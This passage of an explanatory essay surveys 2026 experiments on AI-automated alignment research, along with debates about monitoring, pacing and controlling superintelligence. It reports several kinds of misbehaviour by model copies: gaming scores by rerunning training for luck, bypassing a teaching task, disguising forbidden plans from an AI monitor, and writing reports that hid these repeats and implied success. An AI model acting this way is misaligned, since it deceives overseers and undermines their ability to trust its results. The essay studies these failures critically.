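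Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether some code worked, but it ran the code instead. People caught these tricks and disqualified them. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people cannot verify.

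### Ten failures, 1,601 methods

The next experiment was closer to practical safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Five copies of Claude worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score based on several public tests. A method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test.

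For all ten failures, the top method also worked on a test the copies had never seen, and the methods chosen for further study still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

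The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it, while Claude's figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods each closed 50% of the gap and the measurements were typically off by five points, the highest score would be about 63%. The unseen tests are better evidence that the improvements were real.

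The methods may also have done some harm that the study's safeguards missed. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model less capable, but their check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed the check, yet scores on following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was statistically clear, but ten falls out of ten would be quite a coincidence, even allowing for some of the runs using the same model.

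Claude also needed little originality. 98% of its methods against flattery used the same published technique, and it did no better when the researchers gave it a human starting idea. This suggests that fixing known failures that have good tests mostly takes trial and error, which AI can now do for about $4 an hour.

One part of the study comes very close to Good's condition. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the same ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, using about 2,400 training examples. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

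So a weaker model has done much of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced its score, while Anthropic's own training also had to address problems the audit did not cover, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made versions of o3 seek reward. People had also already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it, and Good's machine would have to help with those decisions too.

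### Cheating by the researchers

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a method they reported. In 26 cases, a copy of Claude had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In eight, a copy tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that had to approve it. That monitor read each method's code before it ran, and a second monitor searched the full records of Claude's work afterward, including its written reasoning. Claude still tended to reveal its attempts to cheat in that reasoning, but a more careful cheater would not write them down, and Chen and colleagues say the copies were not trying very hard to escape detection.

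Cheating in training may also lead to worse behavior. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks went on to undermine safety research.

### Research without a clear score

The results are much less encouraging when the AI has to invent something new and judge for itself whether it has succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

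Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, the same trick that Claude had used most often in the Anthropic study. Fable 5 described its repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The reports also described the new techniques at length without making clear that these techniques were useless, already known or both. Owen and Bye cannot say whether the models meant to deceive anyone. Intent hardly matters to an alignment researcher, because people who believed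 the reports would have adopted a method that did not work.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully solve the task either, although they had probably seen the human paper in training. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

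The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and kept the same approach from then on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions.

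The AI reviewers could often recognize poor research, but the agents still did not know what to do about it. This matters for Carlsmith's first condition. If it is typical, people may get useful help with evaluation before they get automated researchers that do good conceptual work, which is the better order.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. A second trial with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that this could have influenced how they ran it. Newer models have come out since, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Still, the experiments fit Carlsmith's division well. AIs that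 do alignment research are already very good at raising a score, but in these tests they were poor at judging whether an idea was worth pursuing.

### How much time there is

Meanwhile, AI progress has been speeding up. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster.

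OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (quoted in Lermen 2026). The full title of a second METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

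OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

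How much safety research fits into 90 days depends on the kind of research. In the August experiment, Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for a way to fix all ten failures in the early Opus 4.8, so developers could run about 36 such searches one after another. That is plenty of time to address known failures that show up quickly in tests.

Suppose, though, that making the next model safe would take people three years. AI would have to speed the work up about twelvefold to finish it in 90 days. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI could do four fifths of the work instantly, but the other fifth was long experiments and human judgment that nobody could speed up, that fifth alone would take more than seven months. The developers could start some of it before the model was ready, and they would get another 90 days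 with each generation. But a fixed wait helps least with the slow conceptual work that AI has so far done worst.

### If control may be impossible

Some people think the uncertainty is a reason not to build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy agrees because he believes nobody will ever be able to control one, and he recommends narrow AI tools for particular problems instead.

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that asked for less. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Like Yampolskiy, the signatories put the burden of proof on the builders. They leave open that the builders could meet it, though the ban would never end if control is impossible in principle.

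Such a ban is compatible in principle with Carlsmith's plan, because his automated researchers would not be superintelligent. But someone would have to decide how capable an automated researcher could become before the ban applied to it. If Good was right that a machine of ordinary human intelligence is only a short step from an ultraintelligent one, the limit would have to be well below human level to be safe, and that might be too low for the research to succeed.

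On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

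The limits need a measure, and they suggested one from Pachocki, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower figure. Developers can calculate it easily. But two models can predict text equally well when only one has learned to carry out a month-long project, and that model is the more worrying one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He thought that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because such training has already taught some models to please their graders.

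Others would accept, or even welcome, the loss of control. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 25, 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

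Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a single car, since its passenger can still choose where to go and the public can still ban it. It is less clear when AI systems drive all the trucks, run the power grid and manage hospital supplies. Each system would only be completing its assigned task, but if voters wanted people to do that work again, they might find that nobody remembered how.
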